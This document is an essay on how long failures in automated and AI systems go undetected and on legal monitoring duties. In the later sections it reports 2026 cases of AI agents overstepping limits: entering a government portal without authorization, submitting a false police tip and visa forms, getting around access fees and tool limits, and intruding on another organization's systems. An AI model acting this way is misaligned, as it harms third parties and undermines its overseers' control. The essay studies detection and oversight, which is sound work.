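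After trading opened, the server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the firm's main risk monitor sent no automatic alerts and relied entirely on people watching it. It didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already, and its reports became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made the cause hard to trace.

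The emails at Knight had recipients, but nobody had the job of reading them. A better threshold would not have fixed that, and there is no sign that false alarms had worn anyone out.

### Equifax's blind monitor

A broken monitor causes the opposite problem by sending no warnings at all, as has happened with hospital alerts. If the hospital's software normally produces 20 false alarms a day, the team will notice a day with none. At the strictest threshold in the earlier table, the team gets a false alarm about every five days, so a working monitor would still go a whole week without one about a quarter of the time. As the team removes more false alarms, it becomes harder to tell a healthy system from a broken monitor, unless somebody tests the monitor on purpose.

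In 2017, attackers spent about 76 days taking personal data from Equifax, a large US credit bureau, while a security device let their traffic through uninspected. The device was supposed to check encrypted traffic for signs of an attack, but it couldn't because its digital certificate had expired. Customers could still use the website, so the failure caused no visible disruption.

*Data Protection*, an August 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress, describes how Equifax discovered the attack. On July 29, 2017, an administrator doing routine equipment checks found that a device had stopped inspecting network traffic, and replaced its certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator saw signs of an intrusion, and Equifax began to block the addresses involved. The device could probably have revealed the attack much sooner if someone had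 kept it working.

Official reports disagree about how long the device's certificate had been expired. GAO, relying largely on Equifax officials, said it expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (December 2018) said 19 months. The committee's full staff report dates the expiry to January 31, 2016, which is more than 15 months before the attackers began taking data on May 13, 2017, and just under 18 months before the breach was discovered. The committee seems to have reached 19 by counting every calendar month from January 2016 through July 2017. The January date is probably more reliable than GAO's estimate because the committee's staff took it from documents.

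A warning about the underlying weakness had also failed to reach the people who should have installed the fix. In March 2017, a government security team announced the flaw, which was in software that Equifax used on its website for disputed credit records. Equifax forwarded the notice to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date. A scan a week later also failed to find the flaw on that website.

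Security Boulevard's *Equifax Data Breach Could Have Been Entirely Preventable* (2018) reports the committee's finding that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Some people at the company knew about the problem and had noted in its internal vulnerability tracker on January 20, 2017, that the monitoring devices were missing certificates, which limited the company's view of web-based attacks. The attackers began taking data 113 days later.

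## How long do failures last before someone notices?

Published failures have lasted from 45 minutes, at Knight Capital, to more than three years, and nobody knows what is typical. To compare cases, it helps to record when the failure starts, when it first gives a signal that somebody could have noticed, when somebody responsible recognizes it, and when they act. The time to detection runs from the start of the failure to its recognition. Most of that delay was a lapse of attention if a signal came early, but if there was no signal, the organization wasn't measuring the right thing.

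### Who finds faults at Google and Microsoft

Large collections of incidents give more information about who found a fault than about how long it lasted. For *How ML Breaks* (2020), Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood reviewed 96 outages over about 15 years in one of Google's largest machine learning pipelines and found that 60 had causes unrelated to machine learning, such as a scheduler that ran jobs in the wrong order. McGlohon (2021), who cites their work in a talk to reliability engineers, lists badly checked rollouts, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems as the usual causes.

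Papasian and Underwood sorted the outages by cause, so their work is little help with detection times. An ordinary cause can still lead to a silent failure, as when a pipeline joins two tables incorrectly and the model learns from bad data. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) told other engineers that model quality is hard to monitor and that the public therefore detects many incidents first, but he gave no count.

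In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues used Microsoft's incident database to study generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, which sells access to OpenAI's models. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, along with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
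|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Removing the false alarms barely changes the comparison. People found about 39% of the real incidents in generative AI and 14% elsewhere. These people include Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so the 39% is not the share that customers found first.

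One of the paper's monitors shows why people find so many of the failures. It opens an incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour, but a fluent, useless answer doesn't count as a failed call. Chen and colleagues also analyzed a smaller set of severe incidents by hand and found that in 14.5% of them, the service had returned invalid output without an error. They note that users often report such incidents.

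Part of the gap probably comes from how new the services were. Almost 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. The data end in early 2024, so Microsoft's monitoring may have improved a good deal since.

The study reports how long incidents took to mitigate but does not give detection times. Mitigation took an average of 1.12 units of time for generative AI services and 0.65 for other services, but company policy kept the researchers from revealing the length of a unit. Incidents that monitors reported took less time to mitigate than those that people reported, partly because a monitor's ticket often names the failing service and links to instructions for fixing it.

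### A hospital reminder that stopped for three years

Hospitals have used automated advice for decades, mostly from rules that people wrote by hand. These rules don't learn from data, but like the readmission score, they depend on data feeds that change. Adam Wright and colleagues investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (2016).

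The longest-running of those with well-known dates involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. A rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking it. In November 2009, the hospital's internal code for the drug changed, and nobody updated the rule. Patients who already had the old code on their records still triggered reminders, so the number of reminders fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. In February 2013, 39 months later, one of the researchers demonstrating the system noticed that the reminder didn't appear.

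Another of the four malfunctions had the opposite effect, in which a software upgrade triggered many spurious alerts that doctors could see and complain about. Doctors may not realize when an alert is missing, and Wright and colleagues concluded that such failures are particularly hard to detect.

Wright and colleagues also ran a preliminary survey of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Ninety-three percent of respondents had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had them at least once a year. Officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Wright and colleagues judged existing detection systems "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users", as quoted in a later legal analysis, *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*

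The problem also occurred outside Boston. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various healthcare organizations, some with missing alerts and some with false ones.

The fault in the thyroid reminder lasted three years, even though the rule was simple and anyone could have tested it with one fictitious patient. Learned models are harder to test, so a comparable fault in one could plausibly last as long or longer.

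### A month of worse answers from Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to infrastructure, not to the models, which fits what Papasian and Underwood found at Google.

The longest fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. Some users complained early that month, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the fault much worse, and it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, after complaints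 became more frequent and persistent, and released a fix on September 4.

The early complaints were easy to dismiss because so few requests were misrouted. If users complain about 5% of normal answers and 15% of misrouted ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall complaint rate from 5% to 5.08%, which nobody would notice. Misrouting 16% raises it to 6.6%. The average also hid how uneven the problem was. Users sent to the wrong server once were likely to be sent there again, so some had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong.

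Anthropic's tests didn't reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The other two faults started in late August and affected different models on different hardware, which made the reports look inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, so the same change can work on one and fail on another.

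Anthropic had not identified all the affected models when it made its first fix. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, added Claude Opus 3 to the list on September 12, eight days after that fix.

The longest fault therefore took a little over three weeks to detect, though some signal was present for nearly all of that time. It's hard to call this fading attention, because Anthropic had staff, tests and a channel for complaints. But the tests measured the wrong thing, and there were too few complaints to stand out. A smaller company with fewer users would have had even less evidence of the fault.

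### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On March 29, 2024, the news site The Markup published Colin Lecher's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. The chatbot had told landlords they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, both of which are illegal in New York.

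The failure probably began on the first day, since nothing suggests the chatbot ever answered these questions reliably. If so, it lasted more than five months before journalists found it by asking ordinary questions. City staff may have known earlier that some answers were wrong. The site had carried a general warning to business owners that the chatbot could make mistakes, but this didn't help the city find any particular mistake.

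After the failure was reported, the city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it was wrong in some areas and said the city would fix it, but reporters were still getting false legal advice from it days later. In January 2026, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, who had called the chatbot practically unusable, said the city would shut it down. That was about 22 months after the first report, roughly four times as long as it had taken to discover the failure. Better monitoring could have led to earlier discovery, but once the failure was public, the city had the evidence and needed someone willing to act on it.

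### A breach in June and an email in September

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had acted on real websites without permission. In one, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs entered non-public parts of a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the model as one used for research, and OpenAI found the activity in its training and evaluation records. The failure therefore occurred in testing rather than in a product that customers were using.

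Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) draws on OpenAI's account and press reports to give the fullest timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity | About 58 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
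| September 11 | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence directorate | 89 |
| September 22 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| September 24 | The government tells the public | 98 |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to detect the breach and nearly four more to disclose it. The first delay was a monitoring problem, and the second occurred because OpenAI chose to finish its investigation before telling anyone. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

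The government was responsible for the last two weeks of the delay. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, which added little delay, but they waited another 11 days to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. Services Australia doesn't seem to have noticed the breach on its own systems before the email came, so two organizations apparently missed a chance to detect it in June.

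OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Both say there is no evidence that it reached personal records. If it had, the people affected would have been unable to protect themselves for 12 weeks, a third of that time after OpenAI knew.

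### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the site's form, suggesting it might know something about a real case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

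The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. This prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant that no detective saw the tip and questioned its source. The police learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic contacted them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

That was 81 days after the submission, almost as long as Australia waited. Fortune gives no date for Anthropic's discovery, so we can't separate the time before detection from the time between detection and disclosure, as we can for the Medicare breach. Anthropic deserves some credit, since without its search the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder.

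Anthropic published the case two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behavior it found into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages

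All of it arose in evaluations or Anthropic's internal use, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

One set of form submissions may have continued for months. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after the practice versions of the site failed to load. If Anthropic had recognized the May submissions at the time, it could presumably have prevented the ones in August. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That should prevent similar incidents in testing, but customers whose agents need the web to do their work can't take the same step.

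### An intrusion that the first search missed

A more serious case took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the January intrusion wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test, and reported three incidents on July 30. To save time, it had used an AI agent to decide which transcripts might involve internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found the missing set, which included the January intrusion, while preparing records for METR, an independent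 organization that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about intrusions as serious as these four, but a scan can miss incidents it isn't designed to detect, and the October report added less severe cases.

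For about seven months, Anthropic had a complete record of the intrusion that nobody had read. The same was probably true of the false tip and, for about eight weeks, of OpenAI's breach. Storing everything an agent does makes a later investigation possible, but it speeds up detection only if a person or program reviews the records soon afterwards.

### The cases compared

In the table, a stored record that nobody examined counts as an unread signal, although one could also say that these companies lacked a live monitor. Detection times are approximate where the sources give only a month.

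| Case | Where it arose | Time to detection | Finder | Detection to disclosure | Link that broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid reminder | Live use | 39 months | Researcher, by chance | Not known | No monitor |
| Claude's misrouted requests | Live use | Just over 3 weeks | Users, then Anthropic | Up to 2 weeks | Unread signal: early complaints looked normal |
| MyCity chatbot | Live use | Over 5 months | Journalists | Public from the start | Probably no monitor of answers |
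| Intrusion during a cybersecurity test | Testing | About 7 months | Anthropic, preparing records for METR | Under 6 weeks | Unread signal: transcript |
| Medicare portal | Testing | About 8 weeks | OpenAI, in a later review | Nearly 4 weeks | Unread signal: activity records |
| False police tip | Testing | At most 81 days | Anthropic | Included in the 81 days | Probably unread signal: transcript |

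People found all six failures, mostly while doing something other than routine monitoring. In Microsoft's records, by contrast, automatic monitors reported most incidents, even for generative AI. Monitors probably catch most faults in well-run services, but those faults rarely become public cases.

Only the thyroid reminder clearly fits the pattern of attention that fades after launch, because it had worked and then nobody looked after it. MyCity seems to have been unreliable from the start, Claude had an active team throughout, and the other three failures happened in tests. They show how long a fault can last at companies with large budgets and many experts, but not whether older systems get less attention than new ones.

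None of the cases was caused mainly by a missing owner or a lack of staff, but that doesn't mean these causes are rare. Outsiders can seldom see how many people were assigned to a system. A system with no owner has no one to write its post-mortem, and a company has little reason to publish that it had assigned nobody.

### Why published incidents are a poor sample

Organizations rarely publish accounts of failures they catch quickly. If an engineer notices a broken feed in the morning and repairs it by the afternoon, there may be a ticket but no news story. The public record can therefore make failures seem to last longer than they usually do, even if longer failures are only modestly more likely to be published.

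| Time to detection | Failures | Chance of a public account | Expected public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
| 30 days | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| 365 days | 5 | 60% | 3 |

Four out of five of these failures ended within a day. The median duration was one day and the average was about 24, but among the published failures the median was 30 days and the average was 174. Someone who read only the public accounts would conclude that failures usually last for weeks or months.

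Records are also biased in the other direction, because they can include only failures that somebody has found. If Brigham and Women's Hospital had listed its malfunctions at the end of 2012, the list would not have included the thyroid reminder, which had already been faulty for three years. The longest-lasting failures are the most likely to be missing from any list, and nobody knows how many are missing.

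When a failure is discovered often depends on when somebody decides to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it was reviewing old activity after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Without that incident, the breach might have gone unnoticed for eight months instead of eight weeks. Anthropic found the January intrusion because it was gathering records for METR. Several disclosures then came out within a few weeks of one another, partly because companies were searching more, so the cluster doesn't necessarily show a sudden rise in misbehavior.

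Chen and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to severe incidents with a known cause, as incident researchers often do. But in the full data, low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve, because engineers left them for later. A slow decline in quality tends to get a low severity rating, so a study of severe incidents will miss many of the incidents that take longest to resolve.

The organizations at fault wrote most of these accounts, and they chose what to measure and how to describe it. In an early notice, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on September 9, Anthropic said the misrouting fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The post-mortem eight days later reported that 16% were affected in the worst hour. Both can be true, since the fault affected far fewer requests for most of the month, but they leave quite different impressions. In its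 2026 report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved and some details of each case, partly at those organizations' request. This protects systems that may still be vulnerable but makes the dates harder to check.

Companies' own accounts of their failures are sometimes unflattering. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults internally. A company that publishes detailed post-mortems may look worse than one that publishes nothing, so Anthropic's frequent appearance among these cases is weak evidence that its monitoring is worse than its competitors'.

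Practitioners' estimates have roughly the opposite bias. In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, most respondents estimated that finding and fixing a problem takes two days or less. The typical detected failure therefore probably lasts days rather than months. The public cases are better evidence about failures that are slow to be noticed, with delays of weeks to years even in organizations that had the means to look for them.

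## Do laws and regulators keep organizations watching?

Anthropic found the January intrusion while preparing records for an outside evaluator. A legal duty could in principle prompt similar checks of every deployed system, year after year, even if budgets or staff change. The main duties in the United States and the European Union differ a lot in how often they require someone to check a system and in what happens if no one does.

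| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | How often | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 to April 2026 | Banks | List models, have independent staff check them, monitor them in use | Review each model at least yearly | Usually private criticism from examiners |
| US bank guidance since April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Much the same, as sound practice | The bank decides | No criticism for departing from the guidance itself |
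| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI | Collect and analyze performance data under a written plan | Throughout the system's life, with no set interval | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk AI | Monitor it, report risks, keep logs | No set interval | The same fines |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Test, monitor and reassess high-impact AI | The agency decides | The agency must stop using the system or waive the requirement |
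| US medical device rules | Device makers | Investigate complaints and report serious events | Usually within 30 days of learning of an event | Warning letters, recalls, court action |

Only the 2011 bank guidance set a minimum frequency for checking a system that seemed to be working.

### Fifteen years of bank guidance

The bank guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7, is also the longest test of whether such a duty works. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011 and kept it in place for 15 years. It covered the statistical models banks relied on, from credit scores to estimates of trading losses, and applied to machine learning models as banks adopted them.

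A bank was supposed to keep an inventory of its models, have people with no stake in a model validate it before use, and keep checking it afterwards. The later checks in the OCC's text (2011) include confirming that data feeds are still accurate and complete, comparing predictions with outcomes, and comparing the model with alternatives. Banks also had to track overrides, cases in which someone ignores or changes a model's output, because a high override rate often means the model needs revision. If the hospital had such a rule, the names its nurses skip would count as a warning.

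The regulators wanted independent reviewers because people who use a model are less likely to object to errors that benefit them. For example, a lending team with sales targets will complain sooner about a score that turns away good customers than about one that lets in bad ones.

Independent review should also do something to limit the damage when staff leave. A bank's developers had to produce written evidence for their modeling choices, and someone else had to read it critically. The successor at the hospital couldn't tell why the threshold was 20%, but a bank that followed the guidance would probably have had the reason on file.

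The yearly review could require little new work. Reviewers had to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing checks were enough, but they could simply affirm earlier validation work. The regulators described full revalidation at a fixed interval only as general good practice. A bank could therefore reread last year's memo, agree with it, and record a completed review in its inventory, just as it would after studying a year of new outcomes.

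Examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential, so it is hard to establish whether banks monitored their models better. One of the best-documented public cases dates from the guidance's first year. The London traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives. In January 2012, the office began to use a new model of how much the portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank's independent review group approved the model, knowing that staff ran it by copying numbers between spreadsheets by hand. The office was supposed to automate this but never did.

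According to the bank's own 2013 inquiry, one spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as the modeler had intended. This probably halved the volatility used in the risk estimate. The office's reported risk fell by about half when the new model came into use, and the portfolio later lost more than $6 billion.

JPMorgan had independent reviewers and a record of the weakness, but nobody made sure that the office fixed it. One failure in the first year is weak evidence of how banks did over the next 14 years, and the traders' losses had other causes too. Large banks later built sizable validation departments, which probably caught some problems. The guidance very likely improved banks' records. It may well have improved their monitoring too, but there is little public evidence either way.

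### What banks have to do now

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced the 2011 text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance drops the yearly minimum, so how often a bank monitors a model now depends on the type of model, the available data and how much the bank relies on it. It describes inventories as common industry practice and bases the quality of a validation on its rigor, not on the reviewers' position in the organization.

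The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They had already adopted a general policy to that effect in 2021. They can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

Most of these changes are defensible. A bank that gives every model the same yearly review wastes effort on trivial ones, and under the new text it need only list an unimportant model and watch for signs that it has become important. But the bank decides which models are unimportant, and it no longer has a deadline for reviewing them again.

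The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them novel and fast-changing. It therefore covers a 20-year-old credit scorecard but not an AI agent that pays invoices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said a request for information on banks' use of these systems would follow.

The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap in November with a framework that its examiners may use to assess AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. Some of its suggestions address failures described in earlier sections. It suggests that a bank's inventory could link each system to its owner and its monitoring, and that monitoring could cover rare events that might do serious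 harm as well as average performance. An average would hide a harmful payment that an agent makes once in 1,000 requests.

Examiners' questions can have some effect even without a penalty, because a bank that expects a question has a reason to know the answer. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that federal regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own set of questions and document requests for inspecting banks' AI in September.

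But examiners may find it harder to act on poor answers. In August, the OCC (2026) announced new policies that focus formal criticism on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for such criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. If a bank's models are quietly getting worse, the remaining legal risk is that examiners call this unsafe or unsound. They seem unlikely to do so under a higher threshold when the decline is slow and has caused no known losses.

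### Duties in the EU that have yet to start

The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and scoring people for credit.

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks applicants. Under Article 72, the seller must have a written plan for collecting and analyzing data on the software's performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 26, the employer must monitor the software according to the seller's instructions and have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer has reason to think the software poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the seller and the authorities.

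The requirement for authority is valuable, but the flow of data between the employer and the seller is weaker. The seller has to analyze the system's performance, but the employer is the one that learns whether the people it hired did well, and it must pass information on only where relevant. Employers also have to keep the system's logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. Many will not know by then how a new hire has turned out, and investigators of a failure that developed slowly may find the early records gone.

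No regulator has yet enforced the EU AI Act's monitoring duties. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. It is therefore too early to tell whether the Act's large fines lead to better monitoring.

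### What federal agencies did by their deadline

US federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI systems, including monitoring for harm, or stop using them. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set this deadline in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people or organizations.

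In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) compares this memorandum with the Biden administration's 2024 version. Agencies previously had to monitor systems continuously. Now they must have a schedule for reassessing each system, but they choose how often and how thoroughly to do it. Small pilots can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would seriously impede the agency's work.

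Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed it was still developing monitoring procedures and had not completed an independent review. At least five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, neither replied nor posted an updated inventory.

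Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management tool, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. Some of these decisions may have been correct, since a records tool may not be used to make important decisions about people. But an agency that is behind on monitoring a system can comply by reclassifying it instead, which takes much less work.

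That probably helps explain why waivers are rare. An agency has to justify a waiver and report it to OMB, but a system that isn't high-impact doesn't need one. The one waiver FedScoop describes, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers a system the Department of Energy had classified as not high-impact anyway.

Interpretation may also narrow the category. In August 2026, the US government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably doesn't belong in it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU, by contrast, treats software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk.

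Agencies also complied poorly with federal AI rules that came before this memorandum. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the required actions, and nearly half of agencies had failed to publish required inventories. Agencies may have taken some of the unverified actions without leaving a public record, but the inventories were supposed to be public.

### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

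The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had more complete compliance paperwork than most agencies. FedScoop reported that it filled in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four uses or moved them back to an earlier stage.

In October 2025, VA's inspector general, an independent watchdog within the department, began reviewing two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In January, before the full report was finished, the VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of a potential patient safety risk. As MeriTalk reported, VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, and an informal collaboration between two officials was driving its AI work in health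 care.

The full report, the VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Clinicians were using the chat tools for patient documentation, but VA had not classified them as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). Nobody centrally evaluated the prompts or the output that could affect clinical decisions, which limited how well VA could monitor errors. Thousands of health staff used the tools, but TechTarget reports that VA had no way to measure how much of this use was clinical.

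Without that measurement, it was hard for VA to classify the tools correctly. An official can judge a colonoscopy tool's impact from a description because the tool has one purpose. A chatbot's impact depends on whether employees use it to, for example, draft meeting invitations or summarize patients' histories. FedScoop noted in its coverage of the report that VA's pilot of a tool for drafting clinical notes seemed to have more governance in place.

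The inspector general finished analyzing the evidence in February, two months before the federal deadline, so VA may have improved its controls since then. The report made three recommendations.

### Medical devices and the 9% figure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale, but it does not generally require their makers to keep measuring accuracy afterwards. Makers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some devices. A hospital that builds a readmission score for its own patients will probably never deal with these rules.

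People often illustrate the gap by claiming that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a post-deployment surveillance plan. Dolin and colleagues repeat the claim and credit "a recent review". The number almost certainly comes from a 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues read public FDA documents on 692 AI devices authorized between 1995 and 2023. They reported that the documents for 9.0% of the devices, or about 62, contained a prospective study for surveillance after launch.

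A prospective study is a more specific commitment than a plan, and a public summary omits much of what a company tells the FDA or keeps in its own files. Some of the other 630 makers may monitor their devices carefully, and some of the 62 may never have finished their studies. The 9% is evidence that the public can rarely tell whether anyone is monitoring a device, but it doesn't show that 91% of devices go unmonitored.

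Event reports can't replace monitoring, because somebody has to notice an event before reporting it. If software misses a tumor, the doctor may never connect the missed diagnosis with the software. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues examined FDA adverse event data for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

### Better monitoring or better records?

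Supporters of legal duties argue that only an outside requirement survives budget cuts and staff changes. The hospital with 40 models shows how this could work. Its team doesn't have enough hours to audit every model once a year, so without a legal duty the audits don't happen. If the audits were required, somebody would have to tell the hospital's management that it must hire people, retire models or break the rule.

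The federal deadline had some of this effect. Labor says it stopped uses that fell short, and VA says it moved four back to "pre-deployment." These are the agencies' own accounts, and VA's change may make little difference to the people using the tools. The VA inspector general's work is better evidence for the supporters. Investigators who did not depend on the AI program for their jobs or budget examined how staff used the tools, and within three months they warned of a risk that the department had no formal way to track.

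Outside requirements to monitor AI systems can also fade. US bank regulators dropped the yearly review after 15 years, the White House replaced continuous monitoring with schedules that agencies set for themselves, and the EU postponed its rules before they took effect. A legal duty may remain after the data scientist who built a system leaves, but a new government may not keep it.

Critics object that fixed yearly checks are the wrong frequency for most systems. By the earlier formula for the cost of checks and faults, the less stable model in that example costs a total of $3,600 a year if it is checked every two months and $11,100 if it is checked once a year. For the model that needs only a yearly check, a rule that forced one every two months would about triple the cost, from $600 to $1,850.

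In principle, the 2011 guidance avoided the first problem, because it required banks to review a model more than once a year when necessary. But people seem to have treated the minimum as a fixed requirement, and in 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance had never required community banks to validate models annually. A minimum frequency is still useful, even if it is rarely the best frequency. The thyroid reminder in Boston failed for 39 months, and testing it once a year with a fictitious patient would have caught the failure at least two years sooner.

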